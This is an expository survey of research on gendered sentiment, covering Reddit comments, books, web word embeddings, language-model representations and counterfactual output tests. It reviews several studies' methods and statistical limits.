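Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, collected about 10 million comments on politicians from 24 subreddits, posted between July 2018 and December 2019. They averaged the NRC-VAD scores of the words in each comment about a single politician. On the lexicon's scale from 0 to 1, average valence was 0.325 for comments about men and 0.314 for comments about women. Average dominance, the lexicon's measure of power and control, was 0.300 for men and 0.285 for women. With 8 million comments, both gaps are statistically significant, but each is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers also found almost no difference when they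 used a language model trained to classify sentiment.

They then looked for the nouns, adjectives and adverbs most typical of each gender. An ordinary PMI calculation put "Somalian" and "Cherokee" high on the women's list because of two famous politicians, Ilhan Omar and Elizabeth Warren. Marjanovic and colleagues solved this by counting how many different politicians a word described, regardless of how often people used it. "Pantsuit" stayed near the top and the ethnic terms dropped out. Two volunteers sorted the 100 most typical words for each gender into categories:

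| Category | Words typical of women | Words typical of men |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 19 | 3 |
| Clothing | 7 | 0 |
| Family | 6 | 0 |
| Profession or political belief | 7 | 20 |

Negative words were common on both the list for women and the list for men, and the difference between the two was not significant. Volunteers had to rate the words by hand because three general word lists together covered only 32.5% of them.

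People also referred to male and female politicians differently. They used the surname alone in 70% of references to men and 22% of references to women, and the first name alone in 2% of references to men and 25% of references to women. A sentiment lexicon could not have detected this difference, because names have no valence. Some of the difference may be practical, since "Clinton" could mean Hillary or Bill. The sample is also incomplete, because the software identified the right woman in only half of the cases the researchers checked by hand.

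Books show a similar pattern. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, Hoyle and colleagues (2019) took about 37 million pairs of a noun and the adjective attached to it from 3.5 million digitised books, in which a program had analysed the grammar of each sentence. Their model estimates how much a noun's gender raises each adjective's probability above its usual level, separately for positive, negative and neutral uses. Without the sentiment categories and some technical restraints, it would rank adjectives exactly as PMI does.

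The positive adjectives most typical of women include "beautiful", "lovely", "chaste" and "fertile". Those for men include "just", "rational", "brave" and "reliable". Adjectives for women were significantly more often about the body than those for men. Hoyle and colleagues also compared the overall sentiment of the 200 most typical adjectives for each gender. Men had significantly more neutral adjectives, but neither gender had significantly more positive or negative ones.

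For 63 adjectives that people had classed as stereotypically male or female in the 1970s, the correlation between those judgments and the adjectives' gender associations in the books was 0.59. For a longer list of 300 adjectives, it was 0.33. One reason for the mismatch is that writers tend to mention what is unusual. In these books only men are "effeminate", although people judge the word to be highly feminine. An adjective's gender association can therefore be the opposite of the stereotype it expresses.

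The analysis also combines books from a long period and many genres. "Chaste" probably appears because of older writing, and the results are weak evidence of how people describe women online today.

### The web at large

Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, asked the same question about the web as a whole. They used two ready-made sets of English vectors trained on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The GloVe vectors came from 840 billion words and symbols collected up to 2014, and the fastText vectors from 600 billion collected up to 2017. For each of about 19,700 words in the NRC-VAD lexicon, they computed the SC-WEAT score and compared it with the human ratings. The table shows the rank correlations. A positive value means that words closer to women tend to have higher ratings.

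| Rating | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Arousal (how active or excited) | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Words associated with women are slightly more pleasant on average, but the link is weak. Of two words picked at random, the one more associated with women is also the more pleasant one about 52% of the time in GloVe and 55% in fastText, compared with 50% by chance. Among words with a large gender association (0.8 or more in either direction), the correlations with valence rise to 0.17 in GloVe and 0.22 in fastText.

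Caliskan and colleagues link this to the "women are wonderful" effect, the finding that people tend to evaluate women as a group more favourably than men, which Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic described in 1989 and 1994. The word vectors support the effect only loosely, because it concerns what people think of women, while the correlation also includes pleasant words that don't describe people, such as "bracelet" and "cinnamon".

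Caliskan and colleagues then took the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe with at least a medium association with women, and the same number for men, and sorted each set into eleven groups. The groups for men include technology companies, engineering, sport, religion, and war and violence. Those for women include beauty, fashion, cooking, and health and relationships. Two of the groups for women consist largely of slurs and sexual terms but also contain ordinary words such as "girl", "teen" and "Mom", which suggests that a noticeable part of the web's content about women comes from pornographic pages.

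These findings are compatible because the average valence of a list can be high even if some of its words are very negative. In an invented example, 60 of 100 words tied to women are pleasant, with a valence of 0.8, 20 are neutral at 0.5 and 20 are slurs at 0.1. Their average is 0.60. Of 100 words tied to men, 20 are pleasant at 0.8, 60 are nearly neutral at 0.55 and 20 are about war at 0.3. Their average is 0.55, which is lower than the average for women even though none of the words are slurs.

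The two analyses also cover different words. The correlations use only words in the NRC-VAD lexicon, while the groups come from the whole GloVe vocabulary, including names, numbers and capitalised forms. Any slur missing from the lexicon affects the groups but not the correlations.

The link between female association and valence (pleasantness) is stronger when dominance (power) is held constant. In the NRC-VAD lexicon, pleasant words also tend to be powerful, with a correlation of 0.49. Words associated with women are on average a little more pleasant but less powerful, and their lower power makes the overall link with pleasantness weaker. The published correlations imply that, among words of equal dominance, female association and valence would correlate at about 0.20 in both sets of vectors. Words associated with women are thus typically somewhat more pleasant than their power alone would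 predict, which fits benevolent sexism's image of women as sweet but weak.

Word frequency may distort these results too. Caliskan and colleagues found that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe were closer to men, which they interpret as a sign that men are the default in English. Valentini and colleagues found a similar pattern in shuffled text, so at least part of this result may be an artefact. Common words also tend to be more pleasant, with a correlation of 0.23 between frequency and valence. If GloVe wrongly places common words closer to men, it does the same to many pleasant words, and the true link between women and pleasant words could be somewhat stronger than 0.07.

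Results for news text were similar. Ferrer and colleagues applied their method to vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News and found no relevant difference in average sentiment between words associated with women and words associated with men. Prominent topics were clothing, anatomy and cleaning for women, and warfare, sport and crime for men.

### Other languages, and pay gaps

The slight advantage for women in English may not hold in other languages. In *How language shapes prejudice against women*, DeFranza, Mishra and Mishra (2020) examined text from Wikipedia and the web in 45 languages and found less favourable associations for women in languages with grammatical gender than in languages without it. Spanish, for example, sorts all nouns into masculine and feminine, while Turkish does not.

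This does not contradict the English results. DeFranza and colleagues compared languages with each other and measured how close words for women and men are to praise. Caliskan and colleagues worked within one language and measured how pleasant the words nearest to women are. Words for women can be further from praise than words for men even if the thousands of words nearest to women, from "silk" to "recipes", are mildly pleasant.

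It is harder to say whether grammar causes the difference between languages. Related languages often have similar grammar, and their speakers often share much of their history and religion, so the 45 languages are fewer than 45 independent cases. Grammar can also affect the vectors directly. The Spanish word for "war" is feminine and the word for "honour" is masculine, so each occurs with articles and adjectives of its own gender. That could move "war" closer to words for women even if nobody associated women with war.

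Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, looked for links between word vectors and real inequality. They used tweets from 2018 to train separate vectors for each of the 50 American states and Washington, D.C., then measured how close themed sets of words were to women in each. Where words for threats, such as "dangerous" and "toxic", were closer to women, women earned less relative to men. This association accounted for 51% of the variation between states in the gender pay gap. Because the tweets are from 2018, the study provides no evidence about recent language.

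Friedman and colleagues examined adjectives whose gender association varied with the pay gap. Adjectives more strongly associated with women in states with larger gaps had lower valence and dominance ratings than those more strongly associated with women in states with smaller gaps. So although the average valence of words associated with women and men differs little in a large body of text, differences in valence between places may still indicate how women fare.

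The pay gap result calls for caution because it is the strongest of 45, from tests of nine themed sets of words against five measures of inequality. Random sets of words never accounted for more than 8%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect depends on the program that produced the vectors. In a comparison that chose the best words using all the states, the figure was 61% with one version of word2vec and 30% with GloVe. States with large pay gaps also differ from other states in industry, religion and wealth, any of which could affect both wages and tweets.

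### Why average valence is a poor measure of stereotyping

In r/TheRedPill, the three leading topics for women have mean sentiments of −0.120, −0.035 and +0.475. Weighted equally, they average about +0.11, slightly higher than the +0.09 for men's leading topic, power. Reporting only these averages would make a misogynist forum appear to treat women and men alike. Praise for women's looks offsets the negative words about their bodies, although both reduce women to their appearance.

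Marjanovic and colleagues compared left-leaning and right-leaning subreddits with r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum that Reddit later banned. Comments about women had a slightly higher average valence in r/The_Donald than in the left-leaning forums. But among the 50 words most typical of women in each, the odds that a word concerned the body were about eight times as high in r/The_Donald. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.75 to 37, but even the lower end suggests a greater focus on women's bodies in r/The_Donald, despite its higher valence.

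A difference in average valence is not a reliable sign of a stereotype either. The words associated with men in r/dating_advice may be negative because members describe bad relationships, and those on the web may be less pleasant partly because men fight most wars. People could write about these events without believing that men in general are unreliable or violent.

A more useful analysis would report what the words are about, how strongly each is associated with a gender, and how valence and dominance vary within each topic. It would also report how many words are missing from the lexicon, since in a forum with its own slang those may be the most hostile. For r/TheRedPill, the topics alone are more informative than any average. Power ranks first among topics for men and 61st for women.

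## How gendered sentiment is measured inside language models

SentProp's word vectors come directly from PMI values. A language model never computes PMI, but its training rewards it for learning much the same regularities. The model practises predicting the next word of a text from the words before it, or a hidden word from the words around it, and the training program adjusts it to give the correct word a higher probability. By the definition of PMI,

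log p(word | context) = log p(word) + PMI(word, context)

so a good prediction depends on how common the word is overall and on how much more likely this context makes it. Suppose "emotional" is three times as likely as usual after a sentence about a woman. A model that ignores this will give the word a third of the probability it should have there, and training corrects the error even if many of the writers are objecting to the stereotype.

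### From PMI to language models

*InfiniteWalk* (2020) explains that Levy and Goldberg proved that the vectors of the embedding program word2vec, if they are long enough, reproduce a table of PMI values minus a constant. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) extends the analysis from pairs of neighbouring words to a word and all the words before it, as a language model requires.

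Large language models are more complicated than word embeddings, but their vectors show traces of the same co-occurrence statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied the names of months in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the researchers proved that PMI-like statistics with this pattern should arrange the months' vectors in a circle. They found the circle both in word embeddings and inside a large language model. In word embeddings, the circle remained even when they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. If gender works similarly, deleting the sentences that directly link women with a trait might leave much of the association in place.

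In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' preference for stereotypes follows word associations in their training text. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one term, such as whether Italy is full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. For each pair, they computed which version had the stronger pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often words occur together than chance would predict, in a sample of the model's training text. They then compared this with which version the model assigned a higher probability. In two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, PMI and the model's preference were unrelated before training but significantly correlated from step 2,000 onwards. OLMo's preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7% of its main training. The later stages, which turn a model into an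 assistant, changed the correlation little.

Word counts in the training data do not fully explain which gender a model associates with a word. According to *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), speech translation models often give a term a different gender from the one it usually has in their training data, although the data's general skew towards masculine forms does affect them. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) found that the models it studied connected words with the situations they describe through co-occurrence at first and through more complex patterns later. A model may therefore generalise a gender association from many words to one that rarely occurs near "she".

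### Experiments that change the training text

*How far can bias go?* (2024) counted gendered words near 220 occupations in Dolma, a large training corpus, and compared the counts with the genders that the model OLMo gave those occupations. A correlation in a study like this can't prove that the text caused the model's output. Training otherwise identical models on different text is a better test of causation.

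Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. On both of their tests, leaving Reddit out of one mixture moved the gender scores closer to 50%, the score of a model that prefers neither the stereotype nor its opposite. This suggests that Reddit contributes to gender stereotypes in models, but the evidence is weak because they used only one model for each mixture, and scores can vary widely between training runs. In another set of ten models that differed only in their random starting point, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points. The experiment also removed all of Reddit, so it cannot isolate the effect of gendered communities.

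*Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares versions of the model BERT trained on web pages with versions trained on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia versions were sometimes more stereotyped, linking "professor" more strongly to masculine pronouns and "model" more strongly to feminine pronouns than the web versions did.

In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) ran the experiment that comes closest to a study of single communities. They fine-tuned (continued training) six copies of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on posts from a different community or collection. Each copy then answered prompts such as "What do you think about women?" 50 times. They scored the replies from −1 to +1 with VADER, the general sentiment tool that Ferrer and colleagues used.

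| Training text | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added (original GPT-Neo) | 0.344 | 0.261 | +0.083 |
| Cryptocurrency subreddits | 0.236 | 0.242 | −0.006 |
| r/WallStreetBets (share trading) | 0.018 | 0.017 | +0.001 |
| Reddit posts mentioning COVID | 0.017 | −0.057 | +0.074 |
| r/NoNewNormal (against COVID measures) | 0.045 | 0.066 | −0.021 |
| Ummah (a Muslim forum) | 0.214 | 0.172 | +0.042 |
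| ChristianChat | 0.312 | 0.294 | +0.018 |

Fine-tuning clearly changed the general tone. Wald and Pfahler advise against comparing that tone between models, because people who discuss a disease will write more negatively about everything. The difference in tone towards women and men within each model is more informative. It favours women in five of the seven models, and is smaller in all six fine-tuned models than in the original.

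Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Wald and Pfahler give no margins of error, but their 266 prompts cover 15 groups of people, with about 900 replies per group. If the replies' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, differences below roughly 0.05 could easily be due to chance. VADER also makes mistakes, such as giving a positive score of 0.649 to a reply from the r/WallStreetBets model that insulted women's intelligence.

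None of the six sources is a gendered community, and Wald and Pfahler measured the text the models wrote, not the models' internal vectors. A study that matched the sentiment lists more closely would fine-tune several copies of one model on r/askmen and several on r/askwomen, then compare how the vectors for the same words changed.

### Association tests on sentences

Like a word embedding, a language model starts with a fixed vector for each word (or piece of a long word). It then updates these vectors in a series of layers, each of which can add information from other words in the text. The resulting vectors are the model's representations, and they differ from sentence to sentence even for the same word.

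Information about gender spreads between words in a language model. *Guilt by Association* (2026) added an object or activity associated with women to a scene without connecting it to the person described. On average across nine models, the share of replies that guessed the person was female rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. To measure the effect of the word "female" alone, researchers therefore need sentences with nothing else gendered in them.

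The first studies of these representations adapted WEAT, the association test for word embeddings. May and colleagues put names and other words into bland sentences such as "Alice is here" and compared the vectors for whole sentences. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) also tested the vector of the name itself within the sentence. The table gives its results for men's and women's names with pleasant and unpleasant words. A positive number means men's names were closer to the pleasant words.

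| Model | Name alone | Whole sentence | Name within the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (word embedding) | −1.31 | −0.87 | – |
| ELMo | +0.34 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| BERT, base | +0.69 | +0.68 | −0.44 |
| BERT, large | +0.83 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| GPT | −0.43 | −0.64 | −0.35 |
| GPT-2, small | +0.82 | +0.27 | +0.46 |
| GPT-2, medium | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.13 |

The results differ even within one model. In the base version of BERT, the whole-sentence vectors associate pleasantness significantly more with men, while the vectors for the names in the same sentences lean towards women. Tan and Celis conclude that pleasantness is not stereotypically associated with gender in these models, although some models did link men more closely to careers, science or competence.

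However, their significance test is one-sided. It counts how often a random regrouping of the names gives a higher value than the real one, so a strongly negative value can never be significant. GloVe's −1.31 is a large effect in favour of women, and a two-sided test might well have found it significant. That result would also agree with the finding of Caliskan and colleagues that words closer to women in GloVe are slightly more pleasant.

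### Why cosine is unreliable here

Part of the inconsistency may come from cosine similarity. A language model's vectors tend to point in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. A few of the vectors' entries are often very large for reasons unrelated to meaning, and these dominate the cosine.

In an invented example, the word "person" has two vectors, (100, 2) and (50, 1.5), where the second entry measures pleasantness and the first has no meaning. The vector (100, 2) is more pleasant, but its cosine with the pleasantness axis (0, 1) is only 0.02, compared with 0.03 for (50, 1.5). Cosine reverses the order because it divides by each vector's length, nearly all of which comes from the meaningless entry.

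A projection measures how far a vector extends along a chosen direction. Unlike cosine similarity, it does not divide by the vector's length, so the parts of the vector at right angles to that direction do not affect the score. Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, compared the two methods on 399 words that people had rated for pleasantness. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, cosine scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.56 and projections at 0.81. Projection also did better in the top layers of the other four models, though in RoBERTa its correlation was only 0.48.

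### Projecting "person" onto a sentiment direction

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues started with 25 pleasant words, such as "caress" and "sunrise", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "filth" and "jail". They gave each word to the model on its own and recorded the model's vector for it. They then found the boundary that separates the two sets of vectors with the widest margin. The sentiment direction, u, is perpendicular to this boundary.

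Next they generated phrases that end in "person", such as "a young thin … female person". Each phrase contains one word from each of twelve pairs, including young/old, affluent/destitute and male/female, which makes 2¹² = 4,096 phrases. "Person" comes last because in models like GPT-Neo a word's vector can take in information only from earlier words. Its valence is the projection

s(v) = (v · u) / (u · u)

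where v is the vector for "person" and the dot stands for the same sum of products as in cosine similarity. In an invented example with u = (3, 4) and only two pairs of attributes, the projections might be as follows:

| Phrase | Vector for "person" | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| a young male person | (3, 4) | 25/25 = 1.0 |
| a young female person | (4, 2) | 20/25 = 0.8 |
| an old male person | (1, 3) | 15/25 = 0.6 |
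| an old female person | (2, 1) | 10/25 = 0.4 |

The average is 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women. Dividing the gap of 0.2 by the standard deviation of all four values, 0.22, gives an effect size of about 0.9 in favour of men.

In the real models, the effect sizes for male against female showed a slight preference for men in ALBERT (+0.27), GPT-Neo (+0.10) and RoBERTa (+0.10), almost no difference in XLNet (+0.01) and a strong preference for women in T5 (−0.93). Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that negative portrayals of women in the training text may explain the preference for men. Training text may also explain T5's result, since T5 was trained on a cleaned version of Common Crawl, and in the word embeddings built from Common Crawl, words associated with women were slightly more pleasant. However, T5 also differs from the other models in design.

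The usual labels of small, medium and large mean little for these effect sizes, because each pair's effect size depends on the other eleven pairs. Each phrase contains a word from every pair, so all the pairs contribute to the standard deviation that divides each gap. Since every combination appears once, the squares of the twelve effect sizes cannot add up to more than 4. If all the pairs mattered equally, none could exceed 0.58. The value for gender in GPT-Neo is small partly because other pairs had large effects, such as affluent/destitute at 1.10.

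The wording of the phrases also matters. In the main test, the attributes were in a fixed order, with "male" or "female" always next to "person". Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo with five of the attribute pairs in every possible order. "Female" then appeared in 53% of the most pleasant tenth of phrases and "male" in 47%, a slight lean in the opposite direction from the main test. The method can detect a strong association, since "homosexual" appeared in more than 99% of the most unpleasant tenth, but the difference between women and men in GPT-Neo was so small that its direction depended on the wording.

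### Valence before and after self-reflection

*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when a user asks it to check its answer for bias. It applies the same projection, with the same twelve pairs of attributes and fifty seed words, to four models trained to follow instructions: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Where a model splits a word into pieces, the study uses the vector of the last piece, whose projection matched human ratings best, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.87.

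Each model first classified a phrase such as "a young thin … female person" as fitting common expectations, contradicting them or impossible to evaluate. The user then asked the model to review its understanding and repeated the phrase. Zhang and colleagues compared the vectors for "person" before and after this request, using two measures of what they call valence fluctuation.

Global fluctuation is the variance of the projections across all the phrases:

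Global-VF = average of (s − average s)²

If it is zero, "person" has the same valence whichever attributes precede it. Local fluctuation (Local-VF) is the effect size from the earlier study, computed for one pair such as male/female. It is the gap between the two average projections, divided by the standard deviation of all the projections.

Researchers measure differences in sentiment between groups because a sentence can be very positive or negative without being biased. The level of sentiment matters less than whether it changes with the group.

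After self-reflection, global fluctuation fell by between 73% (Mistral) and 88% (Llama 3.1), averaged over three versions of the request. The decline started in the middle to deep layers, and disabling single layers around that point made little difference. Even the request without explicit guidance reduced global fluctuation by 69% on average. Some of the decline may come from the longer conversation, which gives the model more text to draw on when it processes "person", rather than from reconsidering bias. A second turn on an unrelated subject would test this.

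Local fluctuation fell much less consistently. It decreased in only 53% of cases in Llama 3.1 and 70% in Qwen, and in every model it increased for some pairs. Zhang and colleagues interpret the increases as bias that self-reflection makes worse, but local fluctuation can also rise because it is a ratio whose denominator shrinks when global fluctuation falls. If self-reflection halved every difference in valence, global fluctuation would fall by 75% and every local value would stay the same. The limit of 4 on the sum of squares applies here too, so when one pair's value falls, another pair's may rise even if that other pair's gap in valence has shrunk.

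The models' answers are separate evidence for one of the increases. After reflection, Llama 3 8B changed its answer to "cannot be evaluated" for 86.5% of the phrases with "heterosexual" but only 48.1% of those with "homosexual".

The study offers a method for measuring sentiment toward women and men, but Zhang and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about them. The male/female pair is labeled "sex", and "gender" refers to cisgender/transgender. They plot the results for every pair but discuss only height and sexual orientation as examples. They also note that valence doesn't capture warmth or competence. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (2024) measured those two dimensions in twelve models and found clear gender stereotypes for names, with weaker evidence for words such as "woman".

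### Whether the model uses the direction

A sentiment direction can separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change a vector along that direction alone and check whether the output changes. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used this method, called directional patching, on prompts written like film reviews.

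They ran a model on a positive review and stored its vectors. They then ran it on a matching negative review, and replaced the part of each vector that lies along the sentiment direction with the corresponding part from the positive one:

new v = v − (v · u)u + (v′ · u)u

Here v comes from the negative review, v′ comes from the positive one, and u has length 1. If u is (0, 1), v is (5, −2) and v′ is (3, 4), the new vector is (5, 4), which changes only the sentiment. If the model now predicts "great" where it would have predicted "terrible", it uses the direction u.

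Tigges and colleagues used several methods to find sentiment directions. Logistic regression is trained to separate positive from negative words, much like the method of Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues. Mean difference subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one, as SemAxis does. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction that changes the model's output most. The table shows how often patching reversed the output of Pythia 1.4B, at the best layer for each method.

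| Method | Simple invented reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

All three directions affect the output far more than a random one, so the model uses them. But on real reviews, the two directions learned from labelled words reversed fewer than one output in five. A projection onto such a direction can agree well with human ratings and still capture only part of what the model uses. DAS may instead find a direction that suits one set of prompts but works less well on others.

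The experiments also show that in GPT-2, "fail" in "You never fail" starts out negative and becomes positive after a few layers. The fixed vectors behind SentProp cannot change in this way. Models also store the sentiment of a phrase at the comma after it. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every word in real reviews, Pythia 2.8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. A test that uses only the vector for "person" may therefore miss sentiment stored elsewhere.

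Later work has applied patching to stereotypes directly. Yahia and colleagues added random noise to the word for a group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, and then restored the original vectors one position at a time. If the preference was 0.5 originally, 0.1 with noise and 0.3 after one vector was restored, restoring that vector recovered half of the lost preference. They also copied vectors between versions of a model from before and after assistant training, and found that mostly the same positions and layers mattered in both. Their tests included gender stereotypes but measured which wording the model preferred, not how positive or negative that wording was.

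Some associations may be too rare in the training text for a model to represent them as a clear direction. For factual relations, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple linear representation is very likely to form once the related terms occur together often enough in that text. Slang from a small forum might not appear often enough in a general model's training text to reach that threshold.

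The male–female gaps in the projection studies show that the vectors for "person" differ in valence, but not that this difference affects the model's output. A patching test could check this by replacing the valence of "person" in "a female person" with its valence in "a male person" and comparing the model's continuations with and without the change. If the continuations stayed the same, the model would contain the association without using it for that task.

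## How gendered sentiment is tested in what models write and judge

A counterfactual test changes only the gender in a text and checks whether the model's response changes. For example, a tester could give a program that rates emotion the sentence "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and then the same sentence with "dad". The tester doesn't need to know the correct rating, because the program should rate both sentences the same. The test also doesn't require access to a model's vectors, so it works on commercial models whose internals only their makers can see.

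### Two hundred sentiment systems

The sentence about mom comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018), the first test of this kind on many systems. They wrote eleven sentence templates and filled them with emotion words, first names and pairs such as "my wife" and "my husband", producing 8,640 sentences. Fifty teams in a competition had built systems that rated tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence. The teams also had to run their systems on these sentences, and learned only afterwards what the sentences were for. Each of the 219 sets of results contained 1,584 comparisons between a female and a male version.

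Many systems consistently rated one gender higher, but only slightly. The table shows the results for anger.

| Result for anger | Systems | Average gap where the female version scored higher | Average gap where the male version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher for women | 21 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Higher for men | 13 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| No significant difference | 12 | 0.042 | 0.043 |

The twelve systems without a significant difference had the largest gaps between individual sentences, but gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. With so many comparisons, even a tiny average difference can be significant. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.03, an average difference of about 0.003 is enough, even with the strict threshold that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used. The test therefore shows whether a system's scores lean in one direction, but is a poor measure of how unequally it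 scores particular sentences. The direction of the difference also varied with the emotion that a system rated.

### Hurtful completions

Language models write text, so researchers can also give them the start of a sentence about a woman or a man and examine how they continue it. HONEST, a test that Nozza and colleagues introduced in 2021, counts the continuations that contain a word from HurtLex, a list of offensive and hateful words:

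HONEST = continuations with a listed word / (number of prompts × continuations per prompt)

With 15 prompts and 5 continuations each, there are 75 continuations. If 15 of them contain a listed word, the score is 20%.

The original test covered only women and men. *Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025) extended it to non-binary people and to hundreds of ethnic, religious and other groups. The table gives the paper's scores for English prompts about groups in the United States and Britain.

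| Model | US: women | US: men | US: non-binary | UK: women | UK: men | UK: non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom 7B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 26.3% | 27.0% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% | 23.0% | 26.6% | 23.5% | 24.8% | 27.8% |
| Flan-T5 | 6.2% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 5.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Scores for women and men differ little or not at all, and the direction of the difference varies. Non-binary people have the highest score in every row. Scores vary far more by model than by gender, with GPT-4 staying below 1% and Bloom exceeding 25%.

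Most prompts combine gender with another identity, as in "a Black woman", so these scores are not averages for women and men in general. Two groups can also have equal scores but receive different kinds of insult. Elsafoury and Hartmann found crude sexual continuations for prompts about lesbians and Black women, and HONEST counts these the same as any other insult. HONEST also misses stereotypes that contain no offensive word. If a model continued "The woman should work as a" with "maid" and the male version with "surgeon", HONEST would count neither.

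The length of the word list matters too. HurtLex has 3,360 entries for English but only 1,147 for Arabic, some of which are English words. Scores for Arabic were much lower, and Elsafoury and Hartmann attribute part of the difference to the list.

### Regard and sentiment

A sentence's sentiment can differ from how favourably it presents a person. "She was thrilled to get out of prison early" has positive sentiment, but it describes a convict. "She wept for the patients she could not save" is sad, but it shows a devoted doctor. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced the term regard for how favourably a text presents a group of people. They had people label generated text for both sentiment and regard to see how well sentiment could be used to measure regard, and trained a program to recognise regard in new text.

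Regard is closer than sentiment to what most people mean by bias, but it is still a single scale, so a text that repeats a favourable stereotype can score well.

Marjanovic and colleagues studied gender bias in Reddit comments in *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians on Reddit*, and *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) looked for similar bias in words that language models generate. The 2021 study gave six models the names of about 250,000 politicians in seven languages and collected the adjectives and verbs that the models predicted next to each name. In English, the words most associated with male politicians were more often negative than those most associated with female politicians. In most of the other languages, the words for women were more negative.

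This was not a strict counterfactual test, because real politicians differ in more than gender. If the men in the sample included more dictators, that alone could make the words for men more negative. The researchers also had to use a different sentiment lexicon for each language, so some of the variation between languages may come from the lexicons.

### Scoring with a tool that may be biased

Researchers often use one program to judge the output of another, which makes the reasoning partly circular. Suppose a model writes equally warm stories about women and men, but the sentiment tool scores any sentence with "she" 0.02 higher. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model favours women. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found average gaps of about this size for anger.

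The sentiment tool's error can also hide a real difference in how a model writes about women and men. A tool that learned from the same kind of web text as the model may have learned the same associations. If both treat ambition as less attractive in a woman, the model may write about fewer ambitious women, and the tool may score descriptions of those few as unpleasant. The average score for women could then look normal because the model rarely wrote the descriptions that the tool scores low.

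Researchers can swap the gender words in the model's finished stories and score them again. The stories are otherwise unchanged, so any difference between the two scores comes from the scoring tool. If texts about women score 0.05 higher than texts about men, and swapping shows that the tool adds 0.03, only about 0.02 comes from the model. Researchers can also remove the gender words before scoring, as Lucy and colleagues did when they replaced terms for women with "person" in manosphere posts. Neither method removes every clue, since a story about pregnancy still reveals the character's gender.

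A general word list avoids part of the problem because it gives each word the same score no matter who is being described, but it still misses insults that aren't on the list.

### Emotion in women and men

The belief that women are more emotional than men is a stereotype about a trait, and researchers can test for it without scoring the sentiment of any text. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, 2026) told six models to act as a job interviewer who had just decided to hire "Candidate A". The prompt gave no information about the candidate except sex. The models then filled in a standard 100-item personality questionnaire about the candidate, 400 times for each sex in each of four languages.

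One of the questionnaire's six traits is emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. Choi and colleagues measured the gap between women and men as

d = (women's average − men's average) / average standard deviation of the two groups

and compared it with the gap in a large international survey in which people had described their own personalities.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
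|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (US, South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong) | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro (for Japanese) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
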